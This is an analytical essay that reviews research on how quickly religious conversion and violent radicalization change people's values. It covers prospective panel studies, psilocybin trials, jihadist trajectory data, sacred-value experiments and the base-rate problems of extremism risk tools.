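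The stages are weaker evidence for slow preparation than they seem. Most converts in these studies reported tension beforehand, but so do many people who never convert. One study found high tension among Catholic Pentecostals, but no meaningful difference between them and a matched group of other Catholics. In the one contrary result, participants in a Unification Church workshop scored lower on well-being than comparable non-members. Even so, tension is too common to be a good predictor of who will convert or when.

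### How converts retell the past

Nearly all this evidence depends on what converts remember, and conversion gives them a reason to remember their past differently. The sociologists David Snow and Richard Machalek called this biographical reconstruction, and treated it as one of the signs by which an observer can recognise a convert. Someone who now believes her earlier life was empty will look for memories that fit, and she can find them without lying because almost everyone has had some bad months.

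In a passage that James quotes, the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards observed that his parishioners' experiences often seemed "like a confused chaos" at first. He said they then focused on the parts that resembled the steps their church expected, and the other parts faded.

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, found 652 members of his London society whose experience was very clear, and all of them said they had been delivered from sin in an instant. He concluded that deliverance is usually instantaneous. But such complete agreement is suspicious for a psychological process, and Wesley had counted only people with a clear experience to report. Methodists prized the moment of crisis, whereas Catholics, who relied more on the sacraments, seldom went through the same anxiety and release. A Catholic with a similar inner history might have described years of growing devotion.

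Biographical reconstruction can make a conversion seem either more sudden or more gradual than it was, although critics of sudden conversion often use it to support the gradual reading. Converts will remember a crisis if their group admires crises, or a long search if it admires seekers, so a conversion can appear slow when it may not have been. The same doubt therefore applies to Wesley's instantaneous converts and to the first four of Lofland and Stark's conditions. Greil and Rudy suggest trusting converts more about events than about feelings. A convert's report that she met the group soon after moving to San Francisco is easier to believe, and to check, than her report that she was desperate at the time.

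### Conversions without preparation

Some converts insist that nothing prepared them for their conversion. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca used the term "quantum change" for sudden and lasting transformations, including those for which people could name no preparation. The most detailed of the older cases is Alphonse Ratisbonne, a French Jew with no religious belief who walked into a church in Rome in 1842 to pass the time while a friend ran an errand. Minutes later the friend found him on the floor in tears. Ratisbonne said he had seen the Virgin Mary. He gave up his plans to marry, became a priest, founded a mission in Jerusalem and remained in the Church until his death more than forty years later.

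That is good evidence of a large change, because it doesn't depend on Ratisbonne's description of his feelings. It is less certain that nothing prepared him for it. The friend had been trying to convert him and had persuaded him to wear a religious medal and read a short prayer. Ratisbonne treated it as a joke, but he could not get the words of the prayer out of his head for days, and the night before the vision he dreamed of a black cross. He also had a brother who was already a priest, and disliked him for it. James called these conditions slight, which is fair, since thousands of visitors to Rome must have had as much contact with Catholicism and gone home unchanged.

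James admitted that his theory of hidden preparation might not explain the conversions of Ratisbonne or Stephen Bradley, an American who went to bed indifferent to religion and felt his heart begin to race about five minutes later. For such cases, James considered either a religious explanation or a burst of abnormal activity in the nervous system, like an epileptic discharge. Bradley's case is weaker evidence of sudden change than Ratisbonne's. He had thought himself converted since he was fourteen, he had just heard two terrifying sermons on the Last Judgment, and nothing is known of how he lived afterwards.

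Sudden conversions can last. In a follow-up of a hundred evangelical church members conducted for Starbuck, 93% of the women and 77% of the men reported some backsliding, but only six people had abandoned the faith they had converted to. Most had only lost some of their enthusiasm. However, because the sample included only church members, it probably missed many converts who had left.

### Telling a jump from a slope

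A researcher could separate the two readings by measuring people's values often, starting well before anyone knew who would convert. Suppose Marta's score for conservation values rises from 3 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, either in one evening or steadily over eight weeks. If the change came in one evening in the fourth week, weekly surveys would show her still at 3 just before it, whereas a steady rise would already have taken her to about 5. Judging by the German activists' answers, a single score can be off by around 0.8 points, so a gap of two points should be visible even in one person. If her values moved by only one point in total, the gap would be at most half a point, too small to distinguish from measurement error.

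Averaging over many converts reduces the noise but can make sudden changes look gradual. If two hundred people's scores each jump in a different week, the average rises smoothly even though no one changed gradually. Researchers therefore have to line up the scores on the date of each person's crisis before averaging them.

James's account allows values to stay flat until the collapse, so to test it, the weekly questions would also have to cover the supports, such as doubts about the old way of life, how often religious ideas come to mind, and whose company the person prefers. James would be right if these drifted for months before the values moved, but they would explain little if they drifted just as much in people who never converted. Because converts report the values their new community admires, the researcher would also want records of how they spend their money and time and how much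 they drink, ideally from someone outside the congregation.

Such a study would be expensive, because few people convert in any given month. Being asked about God every week might also turn someone's mind to religion. Panel studies that happen to include future converts don't rely on converts' memories, but their surveys are usually too far apart to time the change.

### Converting, drifting and choosing

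The speed of a change also affects whether the person could have considered it in advance. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways of becoming a different person. Someone who opts makes a large decision knowing that it will transform them, as when a couple decide to have a child. Someone who converts changes dramatically, and the change feels more like being seized by something than like making a choice. Someone who drifts takes a series of small, ordinary steps and sees only afterwards how far they have led. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she also applied the idea of conversion to politics, including conversions to and from communism.

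If biographical reconstruction is common, many people who describe themselves as converts may have drifted into their faith. Marta would have decided to go to one meeting, and then to another, without ever deciding whether to become devout.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that even someone who does consider the choice directly may be unable to make it rationally. In standard decision theory, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. But Marta cannot know what it is like to live as a believer until she has done it, and doing it may change the values by which she would judge it. If certain common assumptions about how decisions work are correct, there may therefore be no satisfactory reasons for such choices (Oxford University Press, 2021).

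Suppose Marta rates her present life at 6 and life in a strict church at 3, but would rate church life at 9 if she joined. By her present values, she should stay out. If each life is rated by the values she would hold while living it, she should join, because 9 is more than 6. An Oxford University Press publication discusses a possible compromise between present and future values, and the question of how to reach one. Giving equal weight to Marta's present and future ratings puts church life at 6, the same as her present life. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, question whether people already have preferences on which to base such decisions. If Marta makes up her ratings when someone asks for them, this calculation is less informative than it looks.

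One objection is that Marta could ask other people. *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels* points out that vast numbers of people make similar large choices, so we ought to be able to learn from them. Their experience can't tell Marta what belief feels like, but it could tell her roughly what she would come to care about, which is what she needs to forecast her values. However, a congregation consists of the people who stayed, and they may have revised their memories of what they wanted before. She would learn more from everyone who first attended five years ago, including those who left.

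Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because fatherhood had made his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. He had correctly predicted his new preferences by watching his friends but had not expected to approve of them.

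## What studies that measured converts beforehand found

A prospective study measures people before they change, so it doesn't rely on converts' memories of what they used to be like. Few researchers have studied conversion this way, because they have to question hundreds of people who will never convert to include the few who will. The study most directly about values followed young Chinese adults starting in 2009.

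### Forty-six converts in Hong Kong and Macau

*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) reports six online surveys that asked people about their religion over three years. The researchers recruited participants through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements. In the first two surveys, 455 participants did not call themselves Christian. By the sixth, 46 of them did, and all but two of these converts had previously had no religion. The researchers compared the converts with 92 people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christian throughout, both groups similar to the converts in age, sex, education and household income. The average age was about 24.

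At the start and end of the study, participants filled in a personality questionnaire and the older of Schwartz's two values questionnaires. They also answered questions about low mood, anxiety and stress, and about their beliefs on how the world works, such as whether fate controls events.

Almost nothing in the early answers predicted who would convert. The future converts' traits, values, general beliefs and symptoms didn't differ reliably from those of people who stayed non-Christian. Neither having religious friends nor going through major life events predicted conversion. The exception was the belief that only one religion is true. People who held it had 19.5 times the odds of converting.

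The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 8% of people without this belief converted, their odds would be 0.087. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 19.5 gives odds of 1.7 for people with the belief, which is a 63% chance of converting. That would be a very good forecast from a single question. However, the statistics printed beside the odds ratio are inconsistent, and on the more cautious reading the true ratio could be from about 4 to 100. With a ratio of 4, the chance of converting would be about 25% instead of 63%.

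The belief may also have been an early stage of conversion. It is odd for someone with no religion to think exactly one religion is true, and some participants came to the study through churches. Those who held this belief may already have been listening to Christians for months.

Hui and colleagues go too far in concluding that anyone can become a Christian "without any predispositions or triggering events". One of their main tests had only about two converts per variable, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The converts were somewhat more anxious at the start than the matched non-believers. An earlier four-year study found that women with an anxious attachment style were more likely to convert, though men were not. The result on friends is also weaker than it looks, because the question was about people's closest friends at the first survey. If someone befriended a church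 member a year later and then converted, as Lofland and Stark would expect, the survey would have missed the friendship.

### How much the converts' values changed

The converts' personality traits changed no differently from those of the other two groups, but the groups differed in how five of their ten values changed. Tradition and benevolence became more important to the converts, while benevolence became less important to both other groups. Achievement became less important to all three groups, but especially to the converts. The groups differed on power mainly because the non-believers came to care about it more.

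The fifth value, conformity, became less important to the converts, although according to Schwartz's circle it should rise with tradition. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a highly secular society means resisting social pressure. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result, and they had predicted the opposite.

All these changes were modest. Group membership explained only 3.5 to 5.7% of the variation in how much people's scores on these five values changed. The effect was largest for tradition, where converts gained at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than everyone else. If the changes follow a bell curve, at least a quarter of non-converts gained as much as the average convert.

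Some of the five results could be due to chance, but probably not all of them, because ten tests at the usual threshold produce an average of 0.5 false positives. Only the result for tradition passes a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

Tradition also had one of the least reliable scales, with an internal consistency of 0.35. The figure for hedonism was 0.30. Noise like this tends to hide real changes, so the lack of a result for hedonism means little. The tradition items barely correlate with each other, so it is hard to know what rose. Some rise was also almost guaranteed, because Schwartz defines tradition partly as commitment to the customs of one's religion. The rise in benevolence is statistically weaker but more informative, because its scale was much more reliable, at 0.83, and people can start calling themselves Christian without caring more about those around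 them.

A larger analysis from the same project seems to strengthen the case that religion changes values. *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities* (Chan, Lau and colleagues) compared Christians with non-believers, 695 of whom answered in both 2009 and 2012. In 2012, Christians scored 0.34 points higher on tradition than non-believers who had started at the same level. They also scored lower on hedonism, self-direction and security.

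But this pattern can appear even if neither group changes on average. For example, Christians might average 5 on tradition and non-believers 4, in both years. If a Christian and a non-believer both score 4.5 in 2009, noise has probably pushed both scores towards the middle. By 2012 the Christian's score will tend to drift back towards 5 and the non-believer's towards 4, so Christianity will seem to have raised tradition scores. In the full 2009 sample, Christians scored 1.14 points higher on tradition. With a gap that large, this drift alone would produce the 0.34 if people kept about 70% of their distance from their own group's average, which is an ordinary amount of stability. In the overlapping sample that Hui and colleagues used, the Christians' tradition scores fell slightly.

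### Traits, goals and identity

The psychologist Raymond Paloutzian has argued that conversion, whether sudden or gradual, affects three levels of personality differently. In his view, it hardly changes basic traits, such as extraversion, but it can transform the second level, a person's goals, attitudes, feelings and behaviour, and the third, their identity and sense of what life means. If Marta joined a strict church, for example, she might stop chasing promotion and think of herself as a servant of God, but she would be as talkative and as easily worried as before.

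The Hong Kong results fit this view fairly well. The trait scales were more reliable than most of the value scales, but only the values changed differently in the converts. A less interesting explanation is that converts have a lifetime of evidence about how they usually behave but have only recently heard their church's answer about what matters.

Two much larger panels measured traits. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from New Zealand. According to a summary on the religion website Patheos, the study followed 31,604 people and found no trait changes before conversion. Afterwards, converts became more conscientious, more neurotic and higher in honesty-humility, which includes modesty and a lack of greed. Greed is close to what Schwartz calls power, so this trait may be partly a value. Patheos infers that the changes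 last at least nine years, but nine years was the length of the whole study, and someone who converted in the seventh year was followed for only two more.

In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2023) identified 181 converts to Christianity among about 20,000 Dutch adults who were surveyed eleven times. As their conversion approached, the converts prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. The Hare Krishna recruits who committed themselves before they accepted the group's ideas showed a similar pattern. At the time of conversion, the Dutch converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, but their well-being did not change.

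The table's last column comes from a study, described by Hui and colleagues, in which converts and people close to them recalled what the converts' personalities were like before conversion.

| Trait | Hong Kong and Macau | New Zealand | Netherlands | Recollections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Same as other groups | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Extraversion | Same as other groups | No change reported | Fell | Rose |
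| Agreeableness | Same as other groups | No change reported | Fell | Rose |
| Conscientiousness | Same as other groups | Rose | No change reported | Rose |

People remembered improvement in all four traits. When researchers measured the traits before conversion, three of them fell among converts in at least one country. Of those three, only emotional stability rose anywhere, in Hong Kong and Macau, where it also rose among people who did not convert. The studies cover different populations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that memories of conversion can be wrong even about whether a trait rose or fell. Friends and relatives also remembered improvement, so their reports don't seem to be a complete safeguard.

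The prospective studies found different changes in distress. Converts became less emotionally stable in New Zealand and the Netherlands, but anxiety and stress fell more among the Hong Kong converts than in the other groups in that study. Secularism doesn't explain the difference. Patheos suggests that conversion may isolate people in a secular country such as New Zealand, but Hui and colleagues describe Hong Kong as highly secular too. The Hong Kong converts started out unusually anxious, so part of their improvement may have been a return to normal.

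Smaller changes in faith may work differently from conversions. *Religiosity Change and its Effects on Personality*, a dissertation that used eleven years of Dutch data, compared people's personality and religious belief with their own usual levels. When people became more agreeable than usual, they tended to believe in God more strongly afterwards, and stronger belief also tended to precede a rise in agreeableness.

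### Leaving a religion

People who leave a religion seem easier to identify in advance than people who join one. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, during which 188 left the faith. According to Jarrett's summary, *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (2018), the leavers cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence at the start than those who stayed, and more about self-direction, hedonism and power. Their values then changed in mostly the same way as other Christians' did, except that stimulation became more important to them. The researchers conclude that the leavers' values may have begun to change long before they left.

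Heinz Streib's research group in Germany found signs even earlier. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) draws on two decades of research in Germany and the United States, including data from 502 people whom the group questioned more than once. People who later reported leaving the religion they grew up in were already less religious about eight years earlier, and less inclined to think its texts and teachings were true. They were also more open to experience, less extraverted and less close to other people. The Dutch leavers' beliefs and practices also declined before, during and after their departure.

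Ten years after its original study, Streib's group could re-interview only 53 of the participants, according to Bielefeld University. An earlier chapter from the group, *Predicting deconversion. Concurrent and cross-time correlations in three samples* (2024), lists further predictors, such as a low sense of purpose and low self-acceptance, but reports that some results differed between survey waves. I would therefore put more weight on the finding about weak religious belief, which agrees with the Dutch panel, than on the individual traits.

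Leaving a religion may be more gradual than joining one. A believer's commitment can weaken for years while she still identifies as Christian, and a survey can measure that decline. Someone with no religion who later converts after meeting a persuasive friend may show no comparable change beforehand. But the Hong Kong project also had four times as many leavers as converts, so it could detect smaller differences among leavers.

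Even for leavers, a warning sign eight years ahead helps predict who will leave but not when. It is also hard to predict how leaving will feel, since about half of the Hong Kong leavers initially became less distressed and the other half became more distressed.

### Assigning the experience at random

Even a prospective study cannot show that conversion caused the changes that came with it, because converts choose to convert. Experimenters can't assign people to convert, but they can assign them to experiences that might lead to it.

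Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018), in *Randomizing Religion*, studied an evangelical Protestant course on values and theology in the Philippines. The course had fifteen weekly half-hour sessions, and the researchers analysed outcomes for 6,276 extremely poor households. Six months after it ended, households that had been offered the course were more religious and had higher incomes than the others, but were no more satisfied with their lives. After thirty months, the difference in religious intensity had disappeared, but people in households offered the course were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

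So seven and a half hours of teaching had a lasting effect on which church some people belonged to, but only a temporary one on how religious they were. Some of the 46 converts in the Hong Kong study may likewise have changed little besides the religion they reported, which is how that study defined conversion. However, the trial measured the average effect of being offered a course, so it could have missed a few profound conversions. It also didn't measure Schwartz's values.

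Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, can produce experiences much like those James collected. *Secular Mysticism* recounts the Good Friday Experiment of 1962, in which twenty Protestant divinity students took either psilocybin or a placebo in a Boston chapel basement while listening to a sermon from upstairs. The experiment was designed to compare their experiences with those of religious mystics. It provides little evidence about conversion, because all the students were already training in theology.

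A more recent trial, *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, compared a placebo with doses of 10 and 25 mg. On a questionnaire about life changes, sense of purpose rose by 0.53 points at both doses and by 0.13 on the placebo. Self-acceptance rose by 0.76 points at the lower dose, 0.62 at the higher one and 0.09 on the placebo. Religiousness hardly changed in any group. The drug seems to make people feel that their lives have more purpose without making them more religious, perhaps because taking it doesn't involve learning a doctrine or joining a religious community.

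I am not sure how much of even this effect is real. People can usually tell whether they have taken psilocybin, and those who expect it to change their lives may report that it did. If a stronger experience caused the changes, we might expect the larger dose to have produced more change, though the effect could also level off at 10 mg. Life-change questionnaires also tend to ask people to judge how much they have changed, the same difficult judgment trauma survivors make when they report growth.

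Studies of whether psychedelics change people's metaphysical beliefs have had mixed results. Timmermann and colleagues ran two longitudinal studies, one online and one within a placebo-controlled trial. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* reports that psychedelics moved people in these studies away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and moved some towards panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature. Nayak and colleagues also found more non-physicalist beliefs after a single psychedelic experience. But *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that the group found little or no change when it later followed people over time.

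Beliefs about oneself may be easier to change. *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* found that healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic were less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves after 25 mg of psilocybin, and remained so four weeks later.

### What the gaps between surveys hide

Hui and colleagues think the changes in their converts' values were more likely to be consequences of conversion than causes. But they measured values only in the first and last surveys, three years apart. A woman who became more benevolent in the first year and started calling herself a Christian in the third could have the same scores as one who converted first and became more benevolent afterwards. The early scores show only that the converts' values weren't detectably different at the start, which for some of them was years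 before they converted.

The Dutch surveys, which were more frequent, show that church attendance and prayer rose before people called themselves Christian, so for at least some converts the change in behaviour was not overnight. Their values might still have changed suddenly between two surveys. A yearly survey would miss a surge of devotion that lasted only three months three times out of four.

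One way around this is to study an event with a known date. Schnitker and colleagues (2014), in *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life*, questioned teenagers before a religious summer camp, immediately after it and a year later. A third said they had been transformed at camp. Over the year, those teenagers improved more than the others in well-being and in qualities that help people get on with others, such as patience and gratitude. They did not improve more in their sense of meaning or of connection to the sacred. Improvement in those depended on how much the teenagers took part in Young Life's activities, which suggests that the months around the camp mattered as well as the week itself. The study did not measure these qualities between the camp and the following year, so it cannot show how quickly any of them changed.

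Researchers could also compare recent converts with earlier ones. If values jump at conversion and then stay put, people who converted last month should have changed as much as people who converted two years ago, but if values keep drifting, the earlier converts should have changed more. Hui and colleagues asked about religion in all six surveys, so they could have made this comparison. But with 23 converts in each half, they could have detected only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is as large as the whole effect on tradition. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 800 converts, more than four times as many as the Dutch researchers found among 20,000 people.

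## Radicalization: its speed, and who can be identified in advance

People who join violent movements often leave more precisely dated records than religious converts do. After an arrest, prosecutors gather the suspect's messages, purchases and plane tickets, and reporters interview the suspect's family. But those records mostly show what recruits did, and many people with violent opinions never do anything violent.

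### Opinion and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko regard adopting extreme opinions and taking extreme action as different psychological phenomena, according to *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. They place everyone on two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action, with fewer people at each higher level. At the top of the opinion pyramid are people who feel a personal duty to act for the cause, and below them are people who only justify violence or sympathise with it. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism, to political violence and terrorism.

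The main reason to separate radical views from radical violence is that most people who hold such views never commit such violence. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, estimate that less than 1% ever do. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, add that activism and radicalism are separate dimensions in studies of people's intentions, so a student who goes to more and more marches is not necessarily any closer to planting a bomb.

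Radical opinions can still be a strong predictor of violence, even if most people who hold them never attack anyone. Suppose a town of a million people has 1,000 radicals, ten of whom will carry out attacks, and no other future attackers. A radical's risk of becoming an attacker is then 1%, while everyone else's is zero. Wolfowicz and colleagues report strong correlations between radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

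Neither pyramid measures value change directly. A man may come to justify violence because he has a new belief about who is attacking whom, or take part in it because his brother asked him to, without any change in his values.

### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski attributes violent extremism to three things, which *Making violent extremists* describes as a need for personal significance, a narrative that justifies violence as a way to earn it, and a network of people who believe the narrative. Suppose a twenty-year-old named Tomas loses his job and feels that he counts for nothing. He could regain a sense of significance by retraining or starting a family. But two of his school friends have joined a militant group. The group teaches that his people are under attack, and his friends treat anyone who fights as a hero.

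The need to matter cannot identify recruits by itself, because almost everyone has it. It is also easy to find in hindsight, since most young men have had some humiliation that a biographer could call the turning point, just as most converts can remember a period of tension. Identifying recruits therefore has to depend mostly on the narrative and the network, and Ellenberg (2025) argues that these are inseparable in practice because people take their ideology from the group they belong to.

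The evidence is strongest for the role of social networks. Klausen (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*, reconstructed the lives of 135 American jihadist offenders and found that they nearly always joined extremist peers before publicly expressing a wish to act. In every case where radicalization took only four to six months, close friends or family had drawn the person in. Women were a partial exception, since they more often radicalized privately or online.

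### How long it takes, and from when

Klausen's team used court documents, online posts and interviews with relatives to date 24 kinds of behaviour, such as seeking out a new religious authority, changing dress or buying weapons. They timed each person's radicalization from the first sign of interest in jihadist ideology until the person was arrested, died in a terrorist act or travelled abroad to join a group.

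In *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (2021), Jayasumana and Klausen applied much the same method to 299 American and British jihadists. They also studied 21 violent "incels", members of an online movement of involuntarily celibate men. START's *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018) draws on PIRUS, a database of American extremists. The database has since grown to 3,203 people, according to Jensen, Kane and Akers in *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States*.

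| Source | People | Period measured | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klausen | US jihadist offenders | First interest to arrest, death or travel | 50 months |
| Klausen | The same, without the slowest tenth | First changes in lifestyle to start of planning | 12 months |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | US and UK jihadists | First sign of extremism to final action | 24 months |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | Violent incels | First sign of extremism to final action | 36 months |
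| START | US foreign fighters | First exposure to attempted travel | 18 months in 2005, 13 in 2016 |

The measured length of radicalization depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose Tomas watched a propaganda video in January 2013, began attending a new mosque a year later, grew a beard that June and bought a ticket to Syria that December. The process took 23 months if counted from the video, 11 from the new mosque or six from the beard. Most people who watch one such video lose interest, and the coders looked for it only because they knew the outcome, so counting from the video may make the process look longer than it was. But relatives and prosecutors miss private doubts, which would make it look shorter.

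These figures also measure the time to a crime, which can be much longer than the time it takes a person's desires to change. Ahmad Abousamra, from a suburb of Boston, began watching al-Qaeda videos in 1996, when he was fifteen. He went to Pakistan in 2001 to look for a jihadist group that would take him, and joined the insurgency in Syria in 2011. He probably spent much of the time between 1996 and 2011 wanting to fight but unable to find a way. Opportunity may also explain why jihadists who only went abroad to fight took a median of about 15 months, while those who travelled and also plotted violence at home took about 40 months.

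Radicalization seems to have become faster, though probably by less than Klausen found. In Klausen's study, offenders who began before 2010 took a median of 64 months, and those who began later took 18.5. However, the study followed the later group only until about 2015. If half of all recruits had always needed one year and the other half six, the study would have included only the one-year recruits from the later group, and radicalization would appear to have sped up when it hadn't. START's figures appear to be grouped by the year in which people acted, which avoids this problem, and they show a smaller and uneven fall. Police may also have been arresting suspects earlier, and the Islamic State accepted almost any volunteer, both of which could have shortened the measured times.

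Klausen observed that teenagers from Muslim households often went from first interest to action within months. Those cases date from 2015 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how quickly teenagers radicalize online now. START reports that far-right extremists typically took longer to radicalize than Islamist or far-left extremists.

Two years would still be fast for a large change in an adult's values, which are ordinarily stable. But the typical time is little help in predicting when a particular person will act, since the average among the 299 jihadists was 34 months with a standard deviation of 31. Sex, mental illness and being a convert to Islam made no statistically significant difference to the time taken. In Klausen's smaller sample, converts had seemed to take much longer than people raised as Muslims, but in the larger one the medians were almost identical.

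### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to give it up for any material benefit. A researcher might ask a man whether he would accept caricatures of Muhammad in exchange for better economic conditions in his community. If he refuses, opposition to the caricatures is sacred to him. Many sacred values are much more specific than the ten on Schwartz's circle. "Western forces should leave all Muslim lands" is closer to a policy than to a general goal, though someone may hold it because they value tradition, security or universalism.

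Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, tested whether social exclusion makes values sacred. They surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona and scanned the brains of 38 who had said they would engage in or support violence for jihadist causes. Before the scan, each man played a two-minute computer game of catch with three supposed players with Spanish names. Half the men received the ball only twice in thirty throws.

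After the game, the excluded men were more willing to fight and die for values that had not been sacred to them. Their willingness to fight for sacred values did not rise in the same way, although the scale left room for it to rise. Exclusion did not reliably make more values sacred. When the researchers retested six values that each man had earlier been prepared to trade, an average of 1.5 now counted as sacred among the excluded men and 1.3 among the others. Only 27 men completed this part, so it could have missed a modest effect. About a fifth of the values became sacred even in men who had not been excluded. Either answering dozens of questions about dying for a value makes people less willing to trade it, or the test is noisy.

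*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019) reports on 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. The men rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. The researchers then showed them invented average ratings for the local Pakistani community. When the community appeared less willing to fight, the men lowered their own ratings for both kinds of value. But six months later, nearly all the same values were still sacred to the 18 men the researchers reached.

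In these experiments, exclusion and peer opinion changed how far men said they would go for a value, but there was little sign that they changed which values the men held sacred. The changes appeared within a single session, and none of the men had to act on what they said.

The brain scans are harder to interpret. Hamid and colleagues found less activity for sacred values in areas associated with weighing costs and benefits, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which fits the idea that people follow a rule when a sacred value is at stake. But Pretus and colleagues, who asked nearly the same question, found more activity for sacred values in the left inferior frontal gyrus and also interpreted this as rule-following. The two teams may have measured different parts of that region. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the men's answers are better evidence than their scans.

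### New values or a new cause

Some evidence suggests that recruits acquire new values. Jayasumana and Klausen report that jihadists are rarely religious before they embrace the ideology. In Klausen's American sample, 54% made visible changes to their lives to fit their new piety, such as growing a beard. Tradition probably became more important to many of them, as it did to the Christian converts in Hong Kong, but some may only have been copying their new friends.

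Other evidence suggests that recruits attach old values to a new cause. Jayasumana and Klausen think many young men went abroad for adventure, or to be "a big man with a gun", which in Schwartz's terms would be stimulation and power. They concede that motives are unknowable, and that recruits' own explanations tend to follow the movement's script, much as converts retell their pasts. Kruglanski's account also starts from an existing desire, the desire for significance. *How Needs, Networks, and Narratives Promote a Willingness to Engage In Extremism* defines significance as living up to the values a group cherishes, so a person who has always wanted respect may pursue it very differently after changing friends.

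If Tomas has always looked after his younger sisters, and now believes that fighters in Syria are protecting children from bombs, his world-model has changed, as Marta's did when she read the audit of her charity, but his benevolence may not have. If he also becomes indifferent to his sisters, and stays indifferent after learning that the fighters themselves shell villages, his values have probably changed too.

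None of these researchers measured recruits' values before they joined, so we don't know how common each pattern is. My guess is that recruits usually take up a new cause because of values they already held. In one evening, a person can form a new belief about who is under attack, whereas the prospective studies of converts found only modest changes in values over three years. Months among devout and violent friends could then change the recruits' values too.

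### Who is at risk

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies of more than a hundred possible risk and protective factors. Radicalization was most strongly related to psychological factors and to factors that also predict ordinary crime. The latter usually include low self-control, delinquent friends and a criminal record. Background characteristics such as age, education and income generally had the weakest relationships with radicalization. START likewise reports that most extremists in PIRUS came from middle-class backgrounds and had at least some college education.

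The strongest correlations were only between 0.50 and 0.63, and most were small. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation between people. Most of the studies also measured possible causes and radicalization at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. A man may radicalize because he lost his job, or his behavior at work after radicalizing may get him fired. Klausen's dated histories show the same difficulty. About a third of the offenders dropped out of school, but only half of those did so at the stage the team expected.

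Pretus and colleagues think social exclusion may help to radicalize people, but *Radicalization trajectories*, a later study of dated life histories of jihadists, found no support for the idea that social alienation causes radicalization. Both could be right, because being excluded for two minutes in a laboratory can make someone angrier even if exclusion isn't what leads people to go to Syria.

Klausen concluded that people who are becoming dangerous behave in detectable and somewhat predictable ways. This is true of the offenders in the sample, but the study had no comparison group of people who took up strict religion, argued with their families and never committed a crime. Some of the predictability also comes from the nature of the behaviour. Buying materials for an attack came at the expected stage in every case, but it could hardly have come before the late stages.

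### Ten attackers in a million

Suppose ten people in a population of a million will commit an attack, and a test flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. That would be remarkably accurate for a test of human behaviour. It would flag nine of the ten attackers, along with about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged would commit an attack.

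For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only nine people in the whole population, or about one in 110,000. Testing a smaller group that still contains the attackers is an easier way to raise the share of correct alarms.

| People tested | Attackers among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
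| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |

The last row, which could describe the 1,000 radicals in the imaginary town, is too optimistic because radicals who will never attack anyone resemble attackers much more than ordinary people do. They read the same websites and have the same grievances. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of them, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Someone would also have to find the 1,000 radicals first, without missing any of the ten future attackers.

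Professionals use risk-assessment tools mainly on people who have already come to their attention. Most are structured checklists that leave the final judgment to the assessor. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies published by the end of 2021, which covered six tools. None of the studies assessed people first and then followed them to see who became violent.

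Scores on one tool, the TRAP-18, had an average correlation of 0.62 with violent outcomes, though results varied greatly between studies. But researchers already knew the outcomes, and most of the samples came from public sources such as news reports, which cover warning signs in attackers more thoroughly than in harmless people with the same opinions.

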